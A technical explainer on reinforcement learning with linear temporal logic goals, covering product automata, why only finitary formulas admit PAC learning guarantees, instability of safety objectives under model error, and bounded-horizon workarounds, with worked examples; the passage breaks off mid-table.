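# Making temporal-logic goals learnable in reinforcement learning: finite horizons, automaton-based rewards and approximate formulas

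## Temporal-logic goals in an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing their results. Designers usually state the goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, and the agent learns to make the total large. They can also state the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a whole course of events, such as "eventually reach the exit" or "never enter the fire", and the agent should act to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 to describe how computer programs should behave, and engineers still use it to check software and hardware.

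An engineer who knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can compute the best behaviour directly. This is called reactive synthesis, and Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) note in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a well-developed theory and working tools. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without knowing how the environment responds and has to learn this by acting, a difference that matters a great deal for temporal formulas.

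### The environment and the learner

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a start state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history. Temporal goals often need a general policy. For example, an agent told to visit the kitchen and then the hall must act differently in the corridor depending on whether it has already been to the kitchen.

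The learner knows S, A and s₀ but not P. Alur and colleagues give it a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself, with two operations. "Reset" puts the environment back in its start state, and "step" takes an action and draws the next state at random according to P. The learner finds out about P only by watching these draws. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also allows a generative model, which lets the learner request a draw from any state without first travelling there.

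A labelling function L connects the environment to the logic by mapping each state to the set of basic propositions, such as "goal" or "fire", that are true in that state. A robot's state may consist of a position, a speed and a battery level, but a formula refers only to the labels. The same formula can therefore be used in any environment with the same propositions.

### What the formulas mean

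LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with four temporal operators:

- X a ("next"): a is true at the next step.
- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step.
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before it.

The formula a U b ("a until b") requires b to hold eventually, so a run on which a holds forever and b never does violates it. F a ("eventually a") abbreviates true U a, and G a ("always a") abbreviates ¬F¬a.

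Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that the usual test problems of reinforcement learning fit this notation naturally. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, which is written as G up. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, so the goal is F goal. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and then hold it there. This takes two operators, F G up, meaning that at some point the pendulum is up and stays up from then on. The order of the operators matters, because G F up would allow the pendulum to fall repeatedly as long as it always came back up.

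Any single run either satisfies a formula or violates it, with no partial credit. But the environment is random, so a policy produces many possible runs, and the natural measure of the policy is its *satisfaction probability*:

Pr(L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) … ⊨ φ),

the probability that the sequence of labels along a run of the policy makes the formula φ true (the symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies"). An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve in that environment, and an ε-optimal policy comes within ε of it.

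### Classes of formulas

How hard a formula is to learn depends on how much of a run one must see to know whether the formula is true. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified formulas in roughly this way in the 1980s. The definitions below follow Yang and colleagues and *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023). Every definition except that of the finitary class refers to the prefixes of a run (its first step, its first two steps, and so on) and to some fixed set of prefixes that count as good.

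| Class | A run satisfies the formula when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps pass a test, for some fixed H | a ∧ X a: a is true for two steps |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is good | F goal: reach the goal |
| Safety | every prefix is good | G ¬fire: never enter the fire |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are good | G F charged: recharge again and again |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are good | F G up: end up upright for good |

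The simplest guarantee formula, F goal, is called reachability. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee and safety classes. Real specifications tend to mix classes. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often (recurrence), stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy (safety), and visit the break room at least once (guarantee). The classification covers all of LTL because every LTL formula is equivalent to some combination of recurrence and persistence formulas.

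The classes also differ in what an observer can establish by watching. A monitor can detect the violation of a safety formula such as G ¬fire as soon as it happens, but no finite stretch of avoiding the fire confirms that the formula holds. For an "eventually" goal such as F goal, reaching the goal confirms success. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) point out in *Reactive Safety* that no finite trace proves that such a goal has failed, since even after a million steps without success, the agent may still reach it on the next one. For "recharge again and again", finite observation alone can confirm neither success nor failure.

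### Why not write a reward?

Littman and colleagues built a small environment to show how a hand-written reward can go wrong. The agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The first option passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1−p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and can't leave. The first option always breaks the instruction, so the second is better for any p below 1.

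Suppose we try to express this with rewards. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor γ = 0.8 multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.8 for each step of delay. The first option has a certain penalty of r. In the second, getting stuck has a total penalty of r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r, but this happens only with probability p. At p = 0.1, the second option's expected penalty is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r, so raising r makes the correct option look worse, and no penalty works. The switch happens at p = 0.2, and a designer who does not know p cannot tell which side of it the environment is on. The formula ¬bad U goal avoids this problem because its satisfaction probability is 0 for the first option and 1−p for the second, so the second is better for any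 p < 1.

Discounted rewards on states add up visits to bad states, but the instruction depends only on whether the agent ever visits one. Littman and colleagues point out that one bit of memory, recording whether the agent has visited a bad state yet, fixes the reward. So the example counts against rewards that depend only on the current state, not against rewards in general.

Alur and colleagues add practical reasons for preferring formulas. People find it more natural to describe the behaviour they want as a whole than to assign numbers to individual transitions, and anyone can check a finished policy against the formula, however the agent learned it. An algorithm can also exploit the formula's structure, because the learner has the formula from the start but discovers rewards only by exploring. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025)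 make the more basic complaint that designing rewards is tedious and error-prone.

A temporal-logic formula removes the ambiguity of a badly tuned reward, but Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, observes that formulas are often coarse or under-specified in practice. If the designer forgets to include a requirement, the agent has no instruction about it.

### Tracking a formula with an automaton

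The one bit of memory in the bad-state example is a small case of a general device. For every LTL formula there is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, that reads the labels of a run one at a time and changes state as it goes. Its current state summarises everything about the past that still matters for the formula. For ¬bad U goal, with its two propositions, three states are enough:

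| Current state | Reads neither | Reads "bad" without "goal" | Reads "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeking (start) | seeking | failed | done |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The automaton also needs a rule for which infinite runs it accepts. A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting states and accepts a run if it visits them infinitely often. Here the accepting state is "done", which the automaton never leaves, so reaching it once is enough. Recurrence formulas require the automaton to keep returning to an accepting state. For the office robot's patrol, G F office1 ∧ G F office2, Manganaris and colleagues draw an automaton that cycles through three states as the robot visits the two offices. It passes through its accepting state once per round, so it accepts a run exactly when the robot keeps making rounds forever.

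Some formulas require a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. To accept F G up, the automaton must choose nondeterministically when to start requiring that "up" always hold, because the labels read so far can't show whether it will stay true. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) restricts such choices to special jumps and is otherwise deterministic, which, according to *PlatoLTL* (2026), makes it particularly suitable for use with MDPs.

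The *product MDP* combines the environment and the automaton, which run in parallel. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. In the bad-state example, both options can end at the goal, but the product distinguishes (goal, failed) from (goal, done). If the automaton is nondeterministic, the choice between its transitions becomes an extra action for the agent. The product can be much larger than the environment. With a three-state automaton, it can have three times as many states.

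The learner can build the product without knowing the transition probabilities. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, explain that it can take a step in the environment, update the automaton with the label, and record the two states together. The product also deals with the goal's dependence on history, because a memoryless policy that is optimal on the product yields an optimal finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the automaton as the agent's memory. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states this result as a theorem for its own version of the product. Most practical methods then attach rewards to the product and run an ordinary learning algorithm on it.

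On the product, every LTL goal reduces to reachability. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall the classical argument that the best probability of satisfying the goal equals the best probability of reaching a state from which some policy satisfies it with probability 1. Which states qualify depends only on which transitions are possible, and the exact probabilities affect only the chance of reaching them. A simple formula like F goal can therefore stand in for much more elaborate ones when we ask what a learner can and cannot find out.

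### Two kinds of guarantee

A learning algorithm *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the policies it outputs approach the best achievable value as learning continues. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, has the corresponding property for discounted rewards. Convergence in the limit puts no bound on how long learning takes, so it guarantees nothing about the policy a user has when they stop the algorithm.

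A *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") limits how many samples the algorithm needs. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm draws some number N of samples and then, with probability at least 1−δ, returns an ε-optimal policy. For example, if ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and the best satisfaction probability in the environment is 1, then with probability at least 99% the learned policy satisfies the formula at least 95% of the time. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, all of which the learner knows beforehand, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. For discounted rewards, some algorithms meet this standard with N growing only polynomially. For LTL, Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists only if the formula is finitary.

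Recent work by Palasamudram and colleagues shows how much the two guarantees can differ. Their algorithm for reachability works in stages. At stage k it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. With probability 1, there is a finite stage after which every policy it produces is exactly optimal, which is stronger than convergence in the limit. But which stage that is depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and the learner knows neither. In their test on the Dining Philosophers benchmark, a standard verification problem, the algorithm had settled on an optimal policy by stage 2, but its upper and lower bounds on the achievable probability, which are needed to confirm that the policy is optimal, began to close only around stage 16.

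### The two-route example

The following environment is small enough to compare methods by hand. The goal is the formula F goal, and the agent chooses between two routes once, at the start.

- The *risky route* takes the agent to the goal in one step with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it drops the agent into a trap with no way out.
- The *patient route* takes the agent to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Otherwise the agent waits where it is and tries again, for as long as it takes.

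The risky route has a satisfaction probability of 0.8. On the patient route, the probability of still waiting after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.0066 after 500 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. This probability tends to 0, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1, after an average wait of 100 steps. The patient route is therefore optimal for F goal, with a satisfaction probability 0.2 higher than the risky route's.

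F goal contains no deadline and no penalty for waiting, so any learnable objective that replaces it has to be judged by whether it still selects the slow but certain route over the quick but risky one. Taking the risky route might be sensible if steps cost money, but F goal does not express that preference. A requirement to arrive within 50 steps needs a formula that includes that deadline, which would be finitary. Alur and colleagues used a similar environment to prove that no scheme of discounted rewards fixed in advance produces the right choice for all transition probabilities.

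## Why most temporal formulas cannot be learned with a guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is PAC-learnable if some algorithm gives a PAC guarantee for it in every environment and under every labelling function, with N growing at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. "Reach the goal within 50 steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, while "reach the goal eventually", "never enter the fire" and "recharge again and again" are not.

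The negative half of the theorem has a short proof. It uses two environments that require opposite actions and that a learner can't tell apart until a rare event happens.

### Two environments and one rare event

Both environments have a start state g, a goal h and a trap q. An agent that enters h or q stays there forever. In g it has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and the environments differ only in where these lead:

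| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

The formula is F h. In environment 1, an agent that always takes a₁ eventually leaves g and can only go to h, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. In environment 2, the same policy satisfies it with probability 0.

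Under any policy, the agent leaves g with probability p at each step, whichever action it takes. If it takes a₁ on the step when it leaves, it ends up in h in environment 1 and in q in environment 2, and if it takes a₂, the outcomes swap. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every step gives 0.5 in each, and taking a₁ 30% of the time gives 0.3 and 0.7. Since the best achievable value is 1 in each environment, no policy can be ε-optimal in both for any ε below 1/2.

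Memory doesn't help the agent, because its history contains only failed attempts to leave g until it succeeds, and afterwards it can't go back. An agent that keeps learning while it carries out the task is therefore no better off.

If a learner has drawn some samples but has not yet seen an exit from g, its data are equally probable in both environments. Whatever rule it uses to choose a policy from those data, its chances of being right in the two environments add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

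The probability that N samples contain no exit is at least (1−p)ᴺ. In one of the two environments the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1−p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives the bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p), for δ < 1/2.

For δ = 0.05 the smallest whole numbers that meet the bound are:

| Exit probability p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
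| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 |

For small p the bound is close to 2.3/p, so it grows without limit as p goes to 0. The learner has to fix N without knowing p, and for any N there is a p small enough that N samples are too few. For example, if N is one million and p is one in ten million, the samples contain no exit about 90% of the time, so the algorithm fails at least 45% of the time in one of the two environments.

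These environments are not hard to learn in the usual sense, since they have only three states and a single observed exit shows which action is right. If a learner knew that it was in one of the two and that p was 0.01, it could draw 230 samples from g, toss a coin to choose the action if it saw no exit, and meet the guarantee. Without knowing p, it can't tell when it has sampled enough. Loosening the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.49 doesn't help either, because the bound doesn't depend on ε.

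The two-route example has the same problem if the learner doesn't know that the patient route succeeds with probability 0.01 per step. Suppose it has tried that route many times without success. The route may work very rarely, in which case its satisfaction probability is still 1, higher than the risky route's 0.8. Or it may be a dead end, with satisfaction probability 0. A policy that takes the patient route with probability x loses 0.2(1−x) in the first case and 0.8x in the second. The best hedge is x = 0.2, which loses 0.16 in both cases. For any ε below 0.16, the learner therefore has to commit to one of the two possibilities, and no fixed number of failed attempts is enough to determine which is true.

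### From one formula to all non-finitary formulas

The argument so far covers only F h. To extend it, Yang and colleagues look at the sequence of labels along a run, which they call a word. They call an infinite word *uncommittable* if it meets two conditions. First, it consists of a finite opening w_a followed by endless copies of a finite block w_b. Second, there is a fixed alternative ending, w_c followed by endless copies of w_d, and switching to it after any number of copies of w_b changes whether the word satisfies the formula.

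| Formula | Repeating pattern | Verdict if the pattern never stops | Ending that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | no goal | violated | the goal appears once |
| G ¬fire | no fire | satisfied | fire appears once |
| G F charged | charged | satisfied | never charged again |
| F G up | not up | violated | up from then on |

The finitary formula a ∧ X a has no uncommittable word, because after two steps no ending can change the verdict.

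Given such a word, one can rebuild the two environments around it. The start region becomes a chain of states whose labels spell out w_a and then w_b. In the last state of the chain, the agent chooses between a₁ and a₂. With probability 1−p, either action sends it back to repeat w_b. With probability p, it leaves the chain, and one action leads to a region that repeats w_b forever, while the other leads to a region that spells out w_c and then repeats w_d. The second environment swaps where the two actions lead.

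A run satisfies the formula if it takes one exit and violates it if it takes the other. Every policy therefore satisfies the formula with the same probability that it reaches the correct region, so the same lower bound on N applies. For G ¬fire, the start region and one exit are free of fire, and the other exit leads into fire.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, which accepts or rejects a run according to which states the run visits infinitely often. A cycle is accepting if the automaton accepts a run that repeats it forever, and rejecting otherwise.

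If no path leads from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one, a run that enters an accepting cycle can never end in rejection. A finite prefix is then enough to confirm the formula, which makes it a guarantee formula by definition. Any formula outside the guarantee class must therefore have a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one, and the labels along that path give w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped shows that any formula outside the safety class has a path from a rejecting cycle to an accepting one. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so a non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of them and has at least one uncommittable word.

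Finitary formulas can be learned with a guarantee because an event too rare to appear in the samples is also too rare to matter before the deadline. For "reach h within 50 steps" in the original two environments with p = 0.001, the right action succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.049, and the wrong action never succeeds. This difference is less than ε = 0.05, so a learner that has seen no exit can choose either action.

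To prove that every finitary formula can be learned with a guarantee, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into an automaton, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and run a known PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps. The number of samples depends on that number of steps and on the size of the automaton, but not on p. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

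### A small model error that reverses the best action

Alur and colleagues independently reached a related result for safety formulas. They start from a property they call robustness, which this report calls *stability under model error* for clarity. Suppose an engineer estimates the transition probabilities, computes an optimal policy for the estimated model and runs it in the true environment. The objective is stable if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 such that, whenever all the estimates are within η of the true probabilities, the resulting policy is ε-optimal in the true environment.

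Discounted rewards are stable in this sense. Alur and colleagues show that safety formulas are not, with an example that they adapted from Littman and colleagues. The formula is G ¬fire, and the agent starts in a safe state with two actions:

- Action a₁ keeps the agent in the safe state with probability p₁ and otherwise drops it into the fire.
- Action a₂ sends the agent into the fire with probability p₂ and otherwise takes it to a state that is safe forever.

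In the true environment both probabilities are 1, so staying put with a₁ has satisfaction probability 1, while a₂ leads straight into the fire and has satisfaction probability 0. Suppose the engineer estimates both probabilities as 0.999. In this model, an agent that keeps taking a₁ survives n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ, which tends to 0, so it eventually burns with probability 1. Action a₂ has a 0.001 chance of leading to permanent safety, so it is the best choice in the model. With an error of only 0.001, the optimal policy in the model has satisfaction probability 0 in the true environment, where 1 is achievable, and any smaller nonzero error would have the same effect.

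The estimation error does serious damage in only one direction. If the true value were 0.999 and the engineer had estimated 1, the agent would stay put and lose only 0.001 compared with the best policy. To rule out a PAC guarantee, Alur and colleagues therefore needed environments in which a mistake is harmful either way. They let the agent choose between two resting places. In one environment, the first place is safe, while an agent resting in the second falls into the fire with probability η at each step. In the other environment, the roles are swapped. The agent satisfies G ¬fire with probability 1 if it rests in the safe place and with probability 0 if it rests in the unsafe one.

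Their definition of PAC differs slightly from the one used so far. The algorithm outputs a new policy after every sample, and with high probability at most N of these policies over its whole run may fail to be ε-optimal. Suppose an algorithm meets this definition with N = 1,000 and a 90% probability of success. In each environment, a majority of its first 2,001 policies would then have to be ε-optimal with at least 90% probability. But with η = 0.00005, there is at least a 90% chance that the first 2,001 samples contain no leak, and without a leak the two environments produce identical data. On that data, the algorithm would need to output a majority of policies that are ε-optimal in the first environment with probability at least 0.8, and a majority that are ε-optimal in the second, also with probability at least 0.8. No policy is ε-optimal in both for ε < 1/2, so these events exclude each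 other and their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

This result is weaker than the theorem of Yang and colleagues, who compare the two in an appendix. It shows that no algorithm can learn every safety formula, by giving one that is unlearnable. Their theorem classifies each formula separately, and so finds the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas. But the safety example shows the cause more clearly. A self-loop with probability 1 and one with probability 0.99995 look the same in any short experiment, but an infinite run stays in the first forever and almost surely leaves the second. This sensitivity to tiny changes in probability also limits how faithfully any scheme of discounted rewards can represent a safety formula.

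### Existing algorithms on the same environments

Yang and colleagues also measured how published algorithms behave as p shrinks. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five schemes for turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning and two related methods). The first test used F h in the environment with one good and one bad action, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training many times to estimate how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of optimal. A second test used a grid in which the agent's moves often fail and some cells trap it permanently.

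For each value of p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased, and smaller values of p required more samples. Yang and colleagues show this in the main text for one of the 15 algorithms and report that the others behaved similarly. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't work out the success rate from the number of samples.

The paper says the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows "exponentially" as p falls. If this means exponential in 1/p, it is too strong. Across the experiment, 1/p rises from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100. The tested values of N span a factor of 10,000, and the researchers chose the learning settings so that all the algorithms converged within 100,000 steps. The number of samples needed therefore grew by a factor of at most about 10,000, the square of the growth in 1/p. If it had doubled each time 1/p rose by 10, it would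 have grown by a factor of more than 10²⁹.

The wording probably comes from the plot's layout, in which each of the five values of p is about 0.32 times the one before. If each step multiplies the required samples by a similar factor, the growth looks exponential from point to point, but it is only a power of 1/p. The lower bound grows roughly as 1/p. For a 90% success rate, it rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. That is enough for the theorem, since any growth without limit rules out a fixed N.

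The experiment shows that the slowdown affects algorithms used in practice, at values of p that are not extreme, though it can't strengthen the proof. If anything, it overstates how well these algorithms perform, because the researchers tuned the learning settings to the range of p they planned to test.

### Which objectives can be learned

If F goal cannot be learned with a guarantee, a designer may want to replace it with a similar objective that can. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a test for possible replacements. The test applies to any objective that assigns a bounded score to every infinite run, where the learner seeks a policy with a high expected score. An LTL formula is the special case in which the score is 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation.

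An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. For this result, they do not require the bound on the number of samples to be polynomial.

The proof cuts each run off after H steps and scores it as if some fixed, arbitrary continuation followed. By continuity this changes no score by more than a chosen amount ε′. The cut-off objective depends on H steps only, so a known algorithm can learn an ε′-optimal policy for it. The policy that results is within 3ε′ of optimal for the original objective, since the cut-off can flatter the learned policy by ε′ and undervalue the best one by ε′, and learning itself can lose another ε′. (The paper counts 2ε′, but the difference only affects how small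 ε′ has to be.)

This construction treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. The number of histories grows exponentially with H, so the proof shows that a bound exists but does not give a practical method. Much more efficient algorithms exist for particular objectives, such as ordinary discounted rewards.

A true/false objective is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary. For ε = 0.5, uniform continuity gives a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within 0.5 of each other. Since scores can only be 0 or 1, the two scores must be equal. The first H steps therefore determine the score, which is the definition of a finitary formula. F goal is not finitary because, for every H, a run that never reaches the goal and a run that first reaches it at step H+1 share their first H steps but score 0 and 1.

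The first finitely many steps determine a discounted score to within any chosen error. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the discounted total is multiplied by 1−γ so that the largest possible score is 1. The rewards after the first H steps can then contribute at most 0.99ᴴ. This falls below 0.01 at H = 459, so everything after step 459 changes the score by at most 0.01. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 4,603 steps. The horizon is finite for any fixed γ below 1, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

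Continuity also explains why discounted rewards are stable under model error. When only the first H steps matter much, small errors in the transition probabilities add up over only those steps. Under a safety formula, they add up over infinitely many steps, which is why a 0.001 chance of failure at each step made eventual failure certain.

Yang and colleagues use the test to show that three objectives from earlier work are PAC-learnable: rewards given by a finite automaton, a discounted reward scheme built on an LDBA, and a version of LTL whose operators expire at random times. For two of these objectives, adjusting the settings can bring the objective closer to the original LTL formula, but this increases the horizon H.

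A PAC guarantee for such an objective covers only the new score. Suppose that, in the two environments with p = 0.00001, F h is replaced by a score of 0.99ⁿ for reaching h at step n. In environment 1, always taking a₁ has an expected score of about 0.00099, and always taking a₂ has a score of 0. An algorithm with ε = 0.001 may return either policy and still meet the guarantee, even though always taking a₁ satisfies F h with probability 1 and always taking a₂ satisfies it with probability 0. The discounted objective is learnable here because a very late success adds almost nothing to the score, so the choice between the actions hardly affects it.

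Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an artificial counterexample in which each step is labelled a or b. One particular run, abaabaaab…, with ever longer stretches of a, scores 0, and every other run scores 1. This objective is not continuous, because other runs can share any finite prefix with that run and still score 1. But it is trivial to learn. A memoryless policy in a finite environment has probability 0 of producing that exact sequence, so every memoryless policy is optimal and the learner needs no samples. No LTL formula can express this objective, so it doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem. Yang and colleagues knew of no similar objective in the literature, and they conjecture that their test covers most, if not all, existing learnable objectives.

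### What the theorem assumes

The impossibility result depends on a demanding definition of success, and some parts of that definition matter more than others.

The most important condition is that the algorithm must work in every environment, with no information about the transition probabilities. The proof relies on choosing p after the algorithm has fixed N. An engineer who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 can exclude the bad cases, and guarantees based on such a minimum exist.

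Knowing only which transitions are possible would not be enough. If an exit by the good action instead leads to h with probability 0.9 and to q with probability 0.1, and the bad action reverses these probabilities, both environments allow the same transitions. The best satisfaction probability is then 0.9, and a policy's values in the two environments still add up to 1, so no policy is ε-optimal in both for ε below 0.4. The learner still has to see an exit before it can tell the environments apart, so the same lower bound on N applies.

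Yang and colleagues prove the result even for learners with a generative model, which can sample from any state. This access doesn't help because the informative state is g, where the agent already starts, and each sample from it reveals an exit with probability p. Unlimited computing time doesn't help either, because the bound is on the number of samples, and the samples contain no information until an exit occurs.

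The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a particular environment may be far from it. Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms for LTL goals have worked well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. Under the theorem, an algorithm may still find a good policy after N samples, but the user has no way to know beforehand that N samples will be enough. This matters most for systems such as autonomous vehicles, where people want assurance before they deploy a policy.

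The theorem does not rule out convergence in the limit. In the two environments, a learner that keeps sampling from g will see an exit with probability 1, and it can then choose the right action every time. The first exit takes 100 samples on average when p = 0.01 and 100,000 when p = 0.00001. Alur and colleagues left open whether some algorithm converges in this way for all LTL formulas, and later work took up the question.

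## Cutting the formula off at a finite horizon

Only finitary formulas can have a PAC guarantee, so the most direct workaround is to put a deadline on every temporal operator. "Eventually reach the goal" becomes "reach the goal within H steps", and "never enter the fire" becomes "stay out of the fire for H steps". Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, used a logic of this kind, bounded LTL, with three operators:

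- F≤n a: a is true now or at one of the next n steps.
- G≤n a: a is true now and at each of the next n steps.
- a U≤n b: b becomes true within n steps, and a is true until then.

These operators are convenient but add no expressive power. For example, F≤2 a is short for a ∨ X a ∨ X X a. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms in plain LTL.

When operators are nested, their deadlines add up. The formula G≤100 F≤20 charged requires that, at every step up to step 100, the robot will be charged within 20 steps. Checking this at step 100 can require the states up to step 120, so H is 120. For many runs, it is clear before step H whether the formula holds. A run that reaches the goal at step 7, for example, satisfies F≤50 goal whatever happens afterwards. Henriques and colleagues stop sampling a run as soon as they can tell whether it satisfies the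 formula.

### Learning a bounded formula

The proof that finitary formulas are learnable also gives a learning method. The learner runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment, receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and applies a PAC algorithm for rewards over H steps. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability, and no reward can arrive after step H.

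The automaton for a finitary formula has no cycles except at its final states, so it has to count steps. For F goal, two states are enough ("seeking" and "done"). For F≤161 goal, the automaton needs 162 states to count the labels read so far, plus "done" and "failed". The two-route example has four environment states (start, waiting, goal and trap), so its product with the automaton grows from at most 8 states to at most 656.

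A deadline also makes the best action depend on the time left. Suppose we change the two-route example so that an agent on the patient route can switch to the risky one at any step. For F goal it should never switch. For F≤50 goal it should wait for 49 steps and then switch, because on the last step the patient route has a 1% chance of success and the risky route an 80% chance. Before that, it can wait another step and still take the risky route later. This policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.88. A policy that ignores the time left does worse. Always taking the risky route succeeds with probability 0.8, and always waiting succeeds with probability 0.39.

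The PAC algorithm that Yang and colleagues use is called ORLC. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

where |S| is the number of states in the product and |A| the number of actions. For the original two-route example with H = 161, ε = δ = 0.05 and 656 product states, this comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Most of that is avoidable. An algorithm for H-step problems already keeps track of the step number, so the automaton doesn't have to count as well, and with the 8-state product the bound falls to about 5 × 10¹². Even this is far more than the task requires. A learner that knew there were only two routes to compare could try each about 3,500 times, using fewer than 570,000 steps, and meet the same guarantee by a standard inequality for averages. The bound matters because the learner can compute it in advance,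 but nobody would use it as a sampling budget.

### Deadlines, finite traces and training episodes

The literature uses "finite horizon" loosely, and two other kinds of finiteness are easy to confuse with a fixed deadline.

LTL over finite traces, or LTLf, has the same operators as LTL, but its formulas are true or false of finite runs, which can have any length. A run satisfies F goal whether it reaches the goal after ten steps or ten million. Palasamudram and colleagues note that LTLf goals are reachability goals, meaning that the agent must eventually bring the formula's automaton into an accepting state, with no time limit. The argument with two environments and one rare exit therefore applies unchanged, and LTLf goals have no PAC guarantee in general. Fixing a maximum run length in advance restores the guarantee.

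LTLf also changes what some formulas mean. In LTL, G F charged means "recharge again and again". On a finite run, F charged must hold at the last step, and since no step follows, the robot must be charged then. If it is, F charged also holds at every earlier step. The formula therefore means "finish the run charged", and a robot that charges only once, at the end, satisfies it.

The other kind of finite horizon is an episode limit used only in training. Yang and colleagues returned the agent to its start state every 10 steps, although at the smallest value of p an exit took 1,000 steps on average. They still judged the learned policies by F h, without a deadline, so the reset changed how the learner collected data but not the objective. The objective would change if the learner treated the cut-off as the end of the task, with no reward possible afterward. With ten-step episodes, it would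 then value the patient route at 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 0.10, although the route's true probability of satisfying the formula is 1.

### Which way the error goes

Bounding an operator can make a formula harder or easier to satisfy.

| Original formula | Bounded version | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | F≤H goal | every run that satisfies the bounded version satisfies the original |
| ¬bad U goal | ¬bad U≤H goal | every run that satisfies the bounded version satisfies the original |
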